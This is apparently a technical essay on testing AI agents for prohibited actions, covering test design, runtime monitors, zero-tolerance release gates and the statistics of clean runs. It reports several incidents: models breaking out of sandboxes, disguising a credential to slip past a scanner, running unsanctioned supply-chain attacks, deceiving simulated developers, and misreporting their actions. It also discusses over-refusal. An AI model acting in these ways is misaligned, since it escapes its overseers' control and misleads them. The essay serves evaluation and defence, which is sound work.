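- Blocked progress: the agent cannot finish the task by permitted means, as when PocketOS's agent ran into a credentials problem.
- Misleading tool output: a tool gives the agent false information about what it is working on.
- Injected instructions: an attacker has planted commands in material that the agent reads.
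- Long tasks: the agent has time to lose track of the rule. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

Long tasks are expensive to test in full. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cheaper method. When a long run fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the software replaces earlier material with a summary called a compaction message. AISI started most of its tests from such a message, so that the model behaved as if it were well into a task. The database company should base its test summaries on ones from real runs, because real summaries may leave out the approval rule.

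Some failures occur only when two or more conditions are present at once. Five conditions can combine in 31 ways, and testing each combination 60 times would take 1,860 runs. The company instead tests each condition alone, all ten pairs, and five of the ten possible sets of three. The single-condition tests are still worthwhile because a second condition can hide the effect of the first. For example, a suspicious instruction in a support ticket might make the agent more careful about everything else.

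The wording should vary too, since rewording a request can change a model's failure rate by orders of magnitude. Suppose one wording in 12 makes the agent delete data 60% of the time and the others never do, for an average failure rate of 5%. The chance of seeing a deletion in 60 runs depends on how many wordings the testers try.

| Wordings, picked at random | Runs of each | Chance of seeing a failure |
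|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 8% |
| 12 | 5 | 64% |
| 60 | 1 | 95% |

The company therefore writes 60 versions of each case and runs each version once. If the agent fails one, testers can repeat that version to learn how often it fails. A language model can draft the versions, but someone has to check that none of them gives the agent approval.

| Conditions | Example | Cases | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
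| Ambiguous authority | A manager approves deleting "last year's archive", and two databases fit that description | 1 | 60 |
| Blocked progress | A migration stops because the disk is full, and removing an old production table would free the space | 1 | 60 |
| Misleading tool output | An inventory tool labels a database as a test copy, although customers are still writing to it | 1 | 60 |
| Injected instructions | A support ticket contains a planted request to purge customer records | 1 | 60 |
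| Long task | The agent resumes from a summary of 150 tool calls | 1 | 60 |
| Two conditions | The disk is full, and the inventory tool mislabels a production database | 10 | 600 |
| Three conditions | As above, and a manager has approved deleting "the test copy" | 5 | 300 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **1,200** |

The suite costs $2,400 and leaves 1,800 of the company's 3,000 runs for random sampling.

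### More conditions or more repeats

The company could divide the same 1,200 runs differently. Suppose one case in ten is dangerous, meaning the agent fails in 5% of runs of that case.

| Cases and runs of each | Chance that a dangerous case shows a failure | Dangerous cases exposed, on average | 95% upper bound for a case with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cases, 150 runs | 99.95% | 0.8 | 2.0% |
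| 20 cases, 60 runs | 95% | 1.9 | 4.9% |
| 80 cases, 15 runs | 54% | 4.3 | 18% |
| 1,200 cases, 1 run | 5% | 6.0 | 95% |

Adding new cases exposes more dangers than repeating existing ones, because repeating a case that has already failed exposes nothing new. This comparison assumes that the eightieth case is as likely to be dangerous as the first. Testers usually begin with the conditions that worry them most, so the advantage will be smaller in practice. They also will not think of 1,200 distinct conditions for one database agent.

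Spreading the runs over more cases also makes a clean result in each case less informative. After 15 clean runs, the agent could still fail almost one time in five under that condition. Many cases with few repeats suit a team looking for faults to fix during development. Before a release, when the team relies on clean results as evidence, 60 runs per case is more sensible.

Testers don't have to fix the number of repeats in advance. AISI's open-source tool, optstop, keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. For a prohibited action, the stopping rule must not treat a few clean runs as a precise estimate of zero, as the textbook interval does.

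### Using near misses

An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next test. Failures are too rare at first to guide the search, so testers also score how close each run came to failing. For the database agent, a run could score 0 if the agent stops and asks, 1 if it looks for another way to get access, 2 if it prepares an unapproved deletion command but doesn't issue it, and 3 if it issues the command.

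The company might start with ten runs of each of its 20 cases. Suppose the agent prepares a deletion in three of the ten runs that combine a full disk with a mislabelled database, and scores 0 in nearly all the other cases. Testers would spend many of the remaining 1,000 runs on variations of that case, such as a closer deadline or an administrator who is away, and keep the changes that raise the score. They should reserve some runs for the low-scoring cases, because an agent may delete data without taking any warning steps first.

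*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) gives the percentage of AISI's test runs in which each model reached each stage of a simulated cyberattack outside the scope of its task. The first two stages had no effect outside that scope, so a run that ended there was a near miss. Models did not always reach the stages in the same order, and some reached a later stage more often than an earlier one. Testers who drop every run that misses a stage could therefore discard some of the failures they are looking for.

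In the same investigation, models that held back sometimes reasoned that the attack would be out of scope or harmful, and sometimes that it would run into practical barriers. Many transcripts contained both kinds of reasoning, so the results are only indicative. The difference is still important in a search because it affects what to test next. If the database agent leaves production data alone only because its password doesn't work, the obvious next test is to give it a working one.

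The failure rate in an adaptive search partly reflects how good the search is, because testers keep changing the case until the agent fails. To measure a failure rate for the agent, they need cases that weren't used in the search. AISI used some scenarios for early testing of GPT-6 Astra and the remaining 90 to measure its behaviour. A search can also produce situations that would never arise in production, or in which any sensible administrator would delete the data, so a person should review each failure before anyone acts on it.

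### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of adaptive search on AI agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They tested agents that had learned two simulated tasks by trial and error. In one, the agent drove a car round randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it controlled a humanoid body and failed if the body fell.

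A typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes, and the simulator recorded only whether it fell, so near misses could not guide the search for failures. The agent had fallen far more often during training, so Uesato and colleagues used those records to train a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. To find a failure, they drew a batch of starting conditions at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell.

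| Median across five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time needed by random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time needed with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 humanoid episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the agent had used in training.

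The predictor also guided an importance sampling estimate of the failure rate. This took much longer than finding a failure, because an estimate has to account for all the ways the agent fails, while a search can stop at the first failure. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 by random sampling.

The method assumes that an agent's earlier versions failed in similar ways to the final one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it would not be enough if the failures were completely different. The predictor has to rank situations by risk reasonably well, but its predicted failure rates don't have to be accurate.

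This assumption seems less likely to hold for language-model agents. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction in their sandbox (the closed environment in which they run). Its newer long-running model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way out. A predictor trained on the earlier models' failures would have had few examples of this behaviour to learn from.

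Wu and Hilton's gradient-guided sampling and the driving tests that DNV describes apply the same general idea to other systems. For agents that use tools, OpenAI and AISI have used a simpler guide, the behavior of earlier agents in real incidents.

### What coverage measures

Adversarial coverage is the share of hazardous conditions on a written list that the targeted tests exercise, together with the number of runs for each. The database suite covers all five conditions on the company's list and all ten pairs of them, but only half the sets of three and no larger combinations. Its coverage is 100%, 50% or zero, depending on which of these the company counts. A coverage figure means little without the list and the number of runs.

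A run should count towards coverage only if the agent actually met the condition. If the agent fails an easy early step and gives up before it reaches the full disk, the run provides no evidence of how it would respond to one. In AISI's investigation of Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 (another Anthropic model) frequently reached the limit of its context window, so its rates of out-of-scope action might have been higher in longer tests.

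Testing every condition on the list provides no evidence about conditions missing from it. In the example where half-finished backups cause five deletions a month, the list of five conditions doesn't include half-finished backups, so an agent with that fault could pass all 1,200 runs.

If the tests find failures, the variety among them gives some idea of how much the tests have missed. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from 1953, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the share of failures so far whose kind has appeared only once. If the database agent fails 20 times and 12 of those failures resemble no other, the next failure has about a 60% chance of being a new kind. The estimate applies only to failures that the same tests could produce, and it can't be calculated usefully when the tests find none.

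### The attack-entropy bound

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, claims a mathematical limit on coverage when failures are varied. The subject is runtime monitors, which watch an agent's tool calls and stop it when they match a forbidden pattern. Each rule specifies some triggering calls and a forbidden call that must not follow within a few steps. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of attacks that follow each pattern, from the most common to the least, a monitor with n rules can catch at most

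p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

of the attacks. Zhang measures how varied the attacks are by their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is zero when every attack follows one pattern and rises as attacks spread over more patterns.

Zhang derived eight rules from attacks on GPT-4o mini, then tested them on eight models. The monitor caught 75% of attacks on the DeepSeek model, where entropy was 0.19 bits, but only 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it was 2.81 bits. Across the eight models, detection tended to be lower where entropy was higher (correlation −0.87).

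The bound holds if each rule matches only one pattern and each attack follows only one pattern. The first condition is severely restrictive because one rule can match many patterns. For example, a rule that blocks every deletion without recorded approval matches any attack that ends in such a deletion, whatever steps come before it. Zhang extends the bound to allowlists, which block everything except approved behaviour, but an allowlist can stop a huge number of patterns with very few rules.

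Zhang's measurements also have problems. Zhang calculated entropy only from attacks that the monitor missed, although the bound concerns all attacks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Zhang puts the share of the eight most common patterns at 27%, but the seven largest groups in the paper alone contain 54 of the 135 missed attacks, or 40%. The entropy of 2.81 bits equals that of seven equal-sized groups and leaves out the 81 attacks that fitted no group. Counting each of those as a separate pattern raises the entropy to about 5.9 bits.

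The bound also doesn't explain why rules derived from Gemini's own attacks did no better than the originals, because by Zhang's figures there was room to improve from 6% to 27%.

The bound therefore does not limit what a test suite can find. A single test case can expose several kinds of failure, just as a general rule can block several kinds of attack. The 81 unmatched attacks are more informative because they imply, by the Good–Turing estimate, that the next attack to get past the monitor would have about a 60% chance of following a new pattern.

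### Tests built from incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model designed to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI discovered this while staff had limited, monitored access to the model.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and published the results. In another case, the model disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own.

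OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into adversarial tests. Before restoring limited access, it also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews whole runs. It says that improving the model's results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no failure rates, and because it made several changes together, it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

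OpenAI also replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The model did not always misbehave again, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI could not recreate the original conditions exactly. A single clean replay therefore doesn't prove that a fix worked.

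Developers can also fix an incident too narrowly. Uesato and colleagues restarted their humanoid agents from positions that had led to falls during training. This method often found a failure much faster than random testing. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all those positions and still fell when started from others.

The database company can guard against this by turning an incident into a set of related tests. For the PocketOS incident, every test would have a credential fail in staging with a more powerful one within reach, but the service, task and wording would vary. Developers would see some of the tests while fixing the agent, and testers would hold back the rest to check the fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now says which of its alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model. It also warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability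 across settings.

### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI based its tests of GPT-6 Astra partly on an incident during its own work. In July 2026, it was comparing two simulated computer networks in 122 runs of seven models when agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI then wrote simulated scenarios with similar features to safely test whether other models would do the same.

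AISI measured how often models completed a supply-chain attack outside the scope of their task. Such an attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target relies on. GPT-5.5 never completed one and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, but the rate for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra was 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also deceived simulated developers with fake identities and argued against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

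Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A deletion after such a reply would be a failure under the database company's definition, which requires approval from a person.

AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers meant to block this activity, and says they would probably have stopped much of it. The rates therefore describe what the model attempts without the protection that customers' systems would have. AISI's main concern is that a model may behave differently if it notices signs of a simulation. The rates also apply only to AISI's scenarios, not to ordinary use.

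OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order, with Astra less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to breaking security and safety restrictions across its alignment evaluations. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results could be accurate, since the tests differed in their conditions and in what they counted as a failure. But a customer who had seen only one set could easily have picked the wrong model for the conditions in the other.

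AISI considers past incidents a valuable guide to testing and thinks its method could work on a much larger scale. It says testers also need to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this "an urgent and open technical question".

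## Zero-tolerance release gates

A zero-tolerance gate blocks a system's release if the system takes even one confirmed prohibited action in a stated set of tests, whatever its average score. If the database company applied this rule to its 1,200 targeted runs, a single unapproved deletion would block the release until developers fixed the agent and it passed a new round of tests.

People who favour the rule argue that an average can hide a failure no one would accept. Suppose a new version of the database agent completes 94% of its tasks instead of 90%, but deletes production data once in the 1,200 targeted runs, where the old version never did. A composite score that gives equal weight to completed tasks and clean runs would rise from 95 to about 97. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an update raises an agent's accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds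 a 4% regression on a compliance rule, such as not leaking personal data. That update would pass on a composite score, even though the people who operate the agent would reject it.

They also argue that a failure found in testing is known to be possible, whereas after a clean record the company can only estimate how bad an unseen problem might be. If the company releases the agent unchanged after it deleted a database in testing, and a customer then loses one in the same way, the company will have to explain why it went ahead.

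The obvious drawback is that the rule does not account for how often the failure would happen in use. Suppose the agent deletes data in 5% of runs when three conditions coincide, which happens once in ten million production runs. At a million runs a month, the company should expect one such deletion about every 17 years. A zero-tolerance gate would block this agent as well as one that deletes data a hundred times a month. Supporters can reply that few companies know how often such conditions coincide, and that an attacker may be able to create them on purpose. The rule is easiest to defend when the fix is cheap and the action cannot be undone.

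### Four published designs

Four designs from 2026 build this rule, or something close to it, into the release process. The earliest, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), gives each test scenario a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) followed with a composite score that "hard blocks" override. In October, *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) described a fixed list of critical findings, any of which blocks release. Song's design, published in November, requires an agent to pass every repeat of every safety test.

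| Design | What blocks release | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj, March | A scenario whose pass rate is clearly below its threshold | 7,605 trials of the statistical methods |
| Bousetouane, July | Any condition on a list of hard blocks | 12 agent configurations, but the block never changed a score |
| Zeloni and colleagues, October | Any failed check on a fixed critical list | In use at a consultancy; the simulation tests a different part of the gate |
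| Song, November | Any failed repeat of a safety test | Proposed, with one small software test and one invented example |

In Bhardwaj's design, each failed run counts as evidence about the agent's success rate. The team sets a threshold for each scenario, such as success in 85% of runs, and calculates a Wilson interval for the rate. The scenario passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. With an 85% threshold, an observed success rate of 90% would be inconclusive after 100 runs but would pass after 200. If any scenario fails, the whole suite fails. If none fails but at least one is inconclusive, a person decides.

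This rule applies strictly to scenarios but allows individual failures, because Bhardwaj thinks a single failure "may be statistical noise". If the database company set its threshold at 99.9%, one deletion in 1,000 runs would be inconclusive and a manager could approve the release. Even a scenario with no failures would need 3,838 runs to pass, far more than the 30 that Bhardwaj recommends as a limit for routine use. The evaluation covered five models and three kinds of agent. Sequential testing needed 78% fewer trials, and comparing patterns in the agents' behaviour had an 86% chance of detecting a change that pass/fail results could not detect. These results are useful for detecting that an agent has got worse in general, which is a different task from blocking a release over one forbidden act.

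Bousetouane, who works at the company behind the tool in the paper, combines scores for an agent's behaviour, operating context, compliance and governance by taking their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. A low score lowers this composite more than it would an ordinary average, but not always enough to prevent a release. Three scores of 99 and one of 20 give a composite of 66, just above the threshold of 65 for a conditional release. A hard block, such as a critical safety failure or a breach of the rules on tool use, therefore caps the final score at 64. The report also shows the uncapped score, so that developers can see whether a blocked agent is improving.

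The evaluation hardly tested the cap. Six of the 12 configurations triggered a hard block, but their uncapped scores were all below 57, so the cap changed none of them. The paper reports that the cap improved the prediction of which configurations would fail a separate set of tests, from 0.97 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the published scores give 0.98 with or without it. A hard block stops only failures that its conditions describe and its tests reveal. Two other configurations triggered no hard block and still failed the separate tests. Both used the weakest model, which failed 52% of adversarial turns in a larger trial under the same conditions.

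Zeloni and colleagues built their gate for systems that answer questions from a company's own documents. Their critical list includes leaked personal data, exposed secrets, forbidden phrases and answers that rely on the wrong source. Any of these findings blocks release, even if someone has mistakenly set that check to "observe only". The gate never allows automatic release when evidence is missing.

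Their simulation tested another part of the gate, which compares a new version's pass rate with the old one's. When the new version was 5 percentage points worse, the gate promoted it 22% to 35% of the time, depending on the number of test cases (20 to 200), while a simple comparison of pass rates promoted it 29% to 42% of the time. The gate also blocked 24% to 49% of unchanged versions or sent them to review. The simulation did not include critical findings, but it gives some support to a separate rule for them, because even a careful comparison of averages often misses a real decline on test sets of this size.

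Song's gate uses pass^k, a measure from an earlier agent benchmark. The tester runs each case k times, and the case passes only if all k runs succeed. Song recommends three to five repeats and requires every safety case to pass. In Song's invented example, developers edit the prompt of an agent that reviews customers' posts, and its overall score rises from 91% to 93.5%. (The counts add up to 95.5%.) But the agent now publishes personal data in three of 20 privacy cases, so the gate blocks the change.

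Song's only test used ordinary code with no language model. It checked whether a program that allocates electrical power could distinguish a missing record from a true value of zero. Song acknowledges this and calls a controlled study the most important next step.

Song also describes the safety thresholds as absolute even when there are few cases. But passing a test with few cases does not prove that an agent meets an absolute requirement. Twenty cases repeated five times make 100 runs, and an agent with a 1% chance of failing each run would pass the privacy gate 37% of the time.

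### The chance of passing

Let q be the probability that one of the gate's test runs contains the prohibited action. In a targeted suite, q can be much higher than p, the failure rate in deployment. If the runs are independent, a system passes an n-run gate with probability

(1 − q)^n.

Plotting this probability against q gives the gate's operating characteristic curve. The table shows a few points on the curves for gates of different sizes.

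| Failure rate under the gate's tests | 60 runs | 300 runs | 1,200 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |
| 1% | 55% | 5% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 74% | 30% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 89% | 74% |

A zero-tolerance gate blocks release after a single failure, but the chance of seeing a failure depends on the number of runs. A 300-run gate stops nearly all agents that fail 1% of runs. It is much less useful for distinguishing an agent that fails 0.1% of runs from one that fails 0.01%, since they pass the gate 74% and 97% of the time, respectively.

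In a real suite, some cases are more likely than others to produce a failure, so the chance of passing is the product of each run's chance of passing. For small failure rates, this is close to e^(−m), where m is the expected number of failures in the suite. Suppose the database agent fails 5% of the 60 runs in one case on average and never fails in the other 19 cases. It averages three failures, so it passes about 5% of the time. An agent that fails 0.25% of all 1,200 runs has the same average and about the same chance of passing.

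The formula also shows how low a system's failure rate must be to pass reliably. Suppose the gate has just enough runs that a system with the failure rate it is designed to rule out would pass 5% of the time. That system would average ln(1/0.05), or 2.996, failures over those runs. To pass 90% of the time, a system can average only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, failures, so its failure rate must be about 1/28 of the rate the gate is designed to rule out.

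| Desired chance of passing | How many times better than the tested rate | Failure rate needed for a 300-run gate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 1 in 430 |
| 80% | 13 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 90% | 28 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 95% | 58 | 1 in 5,800 |
| 99% | 298 | 1 in 30,000 |

If the database company requires 3,000 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of that rate, would still fail the gate 26% of the time. Allowing one failure cuts the 28-fold margin to about ninefold, but it requires 58% more runs and the gate is no longer zero-tolerance.

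### Accept-on-zero sampling in factories

Manufacturers used the same arithmetic long before anyone tested AI agents. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories helped develop acceptance sampling, in which an inspector examines a sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch. Each sampling plan has a sample size and an acceptance number, the largest number of defective items the inspector may find and still accept the batch. In an accept-on-zero plan, the acceptance number is zero.

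The American military's main sampling standard, MIL-STD-105, let inspectors accept a batch with a few defects in the sample if the sample was large enough. In 1996, the Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-1916. Under its plans for counting defective items, inspectors accept a batch only if the sample contains none. Such a plan needs the smallest sample for a given level of protection against bad batches, and a buyer who uses it doesn't appear to approve of defects. However, good batches often fail, as the table above shows.

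In 1955, Dodge proposed a compromise called chain sampling, in which an inspector who finds one defect may still accept the batch if the samples from a set number of previous batches were clean. Using this rule with two earlier tests in a 300-run gate would raise the chance of passing from 74% to 86% for an agent that fails in 0.1% of runs, and leave it at about 5% for one that fails in 1%. This calculation is valid only if the agents in the earlier tests had the same failure rate, which is a reasonable assumption for batches from a stable production line but doubtful for new versions of an agent. The rule would also require the database company to release an agent it had just seen delete production data, if the two earlier tests were clean.

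Factories also have the advantage of being able to remove the defects from a rejected batch. MIL-STD-105 allowed a supplier to resubmit a batch only after re-examining every item and removing or correcting the defective ones. A software company cannot inspect every run its agent will ever make and remove the bad ones, so its developers change something, hope they have fixed the cause, and submit the agent again.

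### Retries, smaller suites and narrow patches

Each new attempt gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck, just as restarting a count of clean runs does. If the fixes between attempts do nothing, an agent that fails 1% of its runs has about a 22% chance of passing a 300-run gate at least once in five attempts. A team could also reduce the number of runs, which would make a pass more likely on each attempt.

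| Runs per attempt | One attempt | Two attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 150 | 22% | 39% | 71% |
| 60 | 55% | 79% | 98% |

This can happen without anyone cheating. A developer may sincerely believe that a patch has worked, and a manager may have good reasons for wanting a shorter test. The gate also gives teams an incentive to do fewer runs, because each one is another chance for the release to fail. Song's range of three to five repeats also lets teams choose a shorter test. With 20 privacy cases, using three repeats instead of five would raise the chance of passing from 37% to 55% for an agent that takes the prohibited action in 1% of runs.

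The company can remove much of the problem by setting the test cases and the number of runs before testing starts, then recording every attempt. If it expects to need up to five attempts, it can require 459 clean runs in each. An agent that takes the prohibited action in 1% of runs would then have about a 1% chance of passing any one attempt, and just under a 5% chance of passing at least one of the five. Song adds a rule that an automated system revising an agent's prompts may not alter the criteria for judging the changes it proposes. The rule applies equally well to people.

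A fixed number of test runs does not stop developers from patching only the case that failed. Suppose the database agent deletes a production database because an inventory tool labelled it a test copy. Developers add an instruction to ask a person before deleting anything with that label. The agent then passes all 60 versions of the case, but it might still delete a production backup that a different tool labelled as expired.

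Variants that testers hold back, like those for the PocketOS incident, can expose such a narrow fix only while developers have not seen them. Song therefore restricts access to a protected set of cases. When someone inspects a protected case to find a fault, it moves to the ordinary test suite and a new case replaces it.

Song also keeps each failure that developers have fixed as a permanent regression case, to check that a later change doesn't bring it back. People can update or retire an obsolete case after a review, but cannot drop a failing one to get a release through. This is sensible, but if the company adds one 60-run case a month, its suite will grow from 1,200 runs to 1,920 in a year and each release will cost another $1,440 to test. An agent that fails one test in 10,000 will pass the whole suite 83% of the time instead of 89%. Old cases also reveal little about new kinds of failure,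 as Uesato and colleagues found with the humanoid agent that had learned to handle its earlier falls.

### False alarms

A grader that wrongly reports a prohibited action can block an agent that has taken none. If the grader raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 clean runs, such an agent would have a 74% chance of passing a 300-run gate and a 30% chance of passing the 1,200-run suite. These figures come from the usual formula, with the false-alarm rate in place of q.

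This is why the gate's definition requires a confirmed action. A grader with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 12 clean runs in the company's suite, few enough for someone to read every transcript. The reviewers should agree on a written definition of the prohibited action before seeing any results. They should give a written reason for each decision so that other people can check it.

Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss real failures, especially if a launch is waiting for their answer. If they dismiss one in five, an agent that fails in 1% of runs has a 9% chance of passing a 300-run gate, up from 4.9%. Song's rule helps here because it counts a safety case as failed if the grader cannot reach a conclusion. The company could also count a case as failed if two reviewers disagree.

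A grader should also be shown to be accurate before its results can block a release. Zeloni and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o recognised answers that the source documents did not support. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored from 0.62 to 0.88 across 12 collections of documents. Their gate therefore uses the model's judgements only for review at first. The model can block a release only after the company has compared its judgements with human labels for the same kind of work, preferably on at least 100 examples. The company must repeat the comparison if it changes the model. For safety rules, Song prefers fixed checks in code wherever possible, which would suit the database company because the command log records every attempted deletion.

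### Refusing useful work

An agent that refuses every task would pass any zero-tolerance gate. Making a real agent stricter can also make it less useful. A stricter prompt eliminated policy violations by Microsoft's demonstration agent but made it mishandle 47% of normal requests. Developers under pressure to pass a gate may choose a similar fix without noticing that the agent handles normal requests worse.

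Song proposes counting avoidable abstentions, cases in which the agent refuses or hands the task to a person although it has the evidence and authority it needs. A release fails if it has too many. The database company could write a safe version of each hazardous case. In the hazardous version, a manager approves deleting "last year's archive" when two databases fit that description, so the agent should ask which one. In the safe version, the manager names the database, so the agent should delete it.

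The company can then run the old and new versions on the same useful tasks. Tasks with the same result for both versions say nothing about which is better, so the comparison uses only the tasks that one version completed and the other did not. Let a be the number that only the old version completed and b the number that only the new version completed. McNemar's test, which Song recommends for such comparisons, calculates

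(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b).

Suppose that in 200 tasks, a is 24 and b is 8. The result is 7.0, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the new version is probably less useful. With 50 tasks and the same proportions, a would be 6 and b would be 2. The result would be only 1.1, so the company could easily overlook the same loss of usefulness. It should choose the number of tasks according to the largest loss it would accept, because a nonsignificant result may only mean that the test was too small.

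Song has a stricter rule for automated changes to prompts. A candidate prompt must produce no prohibited actions, do at least as well as the current version on every family of tests, and do better on at least one. This prevents a developer from trading safety for usefulness, or the reverse. But scores vary by chance, so a candidate as good as the current version would often score slightly lower on at least one family and be rejected.

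### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done.

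According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive and not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and said it would concentrate on making future models safer.

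Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up too easily when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A comparable version of the database agent would finish more migrations because it more readily deletes whatever is in the way. A gate that measured only completed tasks would favour that version, but an agent that stops at the first error would do better if the gate measured only deletions.

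The reports describe a bar and a comparison with the previous model, but they do not mention a published rule under which one failure blocks release. OpenAI also seems not to apply such a rule to every unwanted action, since it earlier released GPT-5.6 Sol despite finding rare actions in simulation that users would strongly object to. The September decision shows that a large developer will hold back a finished model because of how it behaves in tests, but outsiders cannot calculate the chance that another model with the same faults would pass.

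OpenAI has also described checks at earlier points in a model's development. On the day it announced the decision, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, although OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back.

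Reviews at the earlier stages cover a risk that a gate before public release would miss. According to Mint, many of the publicly known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never planned to release.

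## When clean runs are weaker evidence than the formula assumes

The rule of three and the zero-tolerance gate both depend on 3,000 clean runs being independent samples of the agent's work in production, and on the grader missing nothing. Few test records meet these conditions. Part of the disagreement between evaluators who count clean runs and those who look for evidence elsewhere is about how much evidence a record provides when it doesn't meet them, and whether more runs would compensate.

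### Repeated scenarios

Suppose the database company reaches 3,000 runs by writing 300 scenarios and running each one ten times. An agent that handles a scenario safely once will probably do so again, so a repeat adds less evidence than a run of a new scenario. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if every run of a scenario has the same result. With m runs per scenario, the design effect is

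1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the 3,000 runs provide about as much evidence as 545 independent runs. The bound on the failure rate rises from 0.10% to 0.55%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a related correction for benchmarks whose questions come in groups. That correction counts a group of perfectly correlated questions as a single observation.

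When the tests show no failures, the effective sample size is only a guide. The company cannot measure ρ from a clean record, because every run has the same result, so it must assume a value or use one from an earlier test. Even the right value of ρ does not determine the bound. The design effect corrects the variance of an average, but the bound depends on the chance that every run is clean, which also depends on how failures are spread across scenarios.

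If dangerous scenarios make the agent fail half the time and the rest never do, ρ is about 0.5 and the bound is 0.50%. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which scenarios can have any failure rate from 0 to 1. When ρ is 0.5, this model gives the chance that ten runs of one scenario are all clean as

(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3)…(1 − p/10).

Raising this to the power of 300 and setting it equal to 0.05 gives a bound of 0.34%.

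| Correlation within a scenario | Effective runs | Bound from effective runs | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% | 0.34% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |

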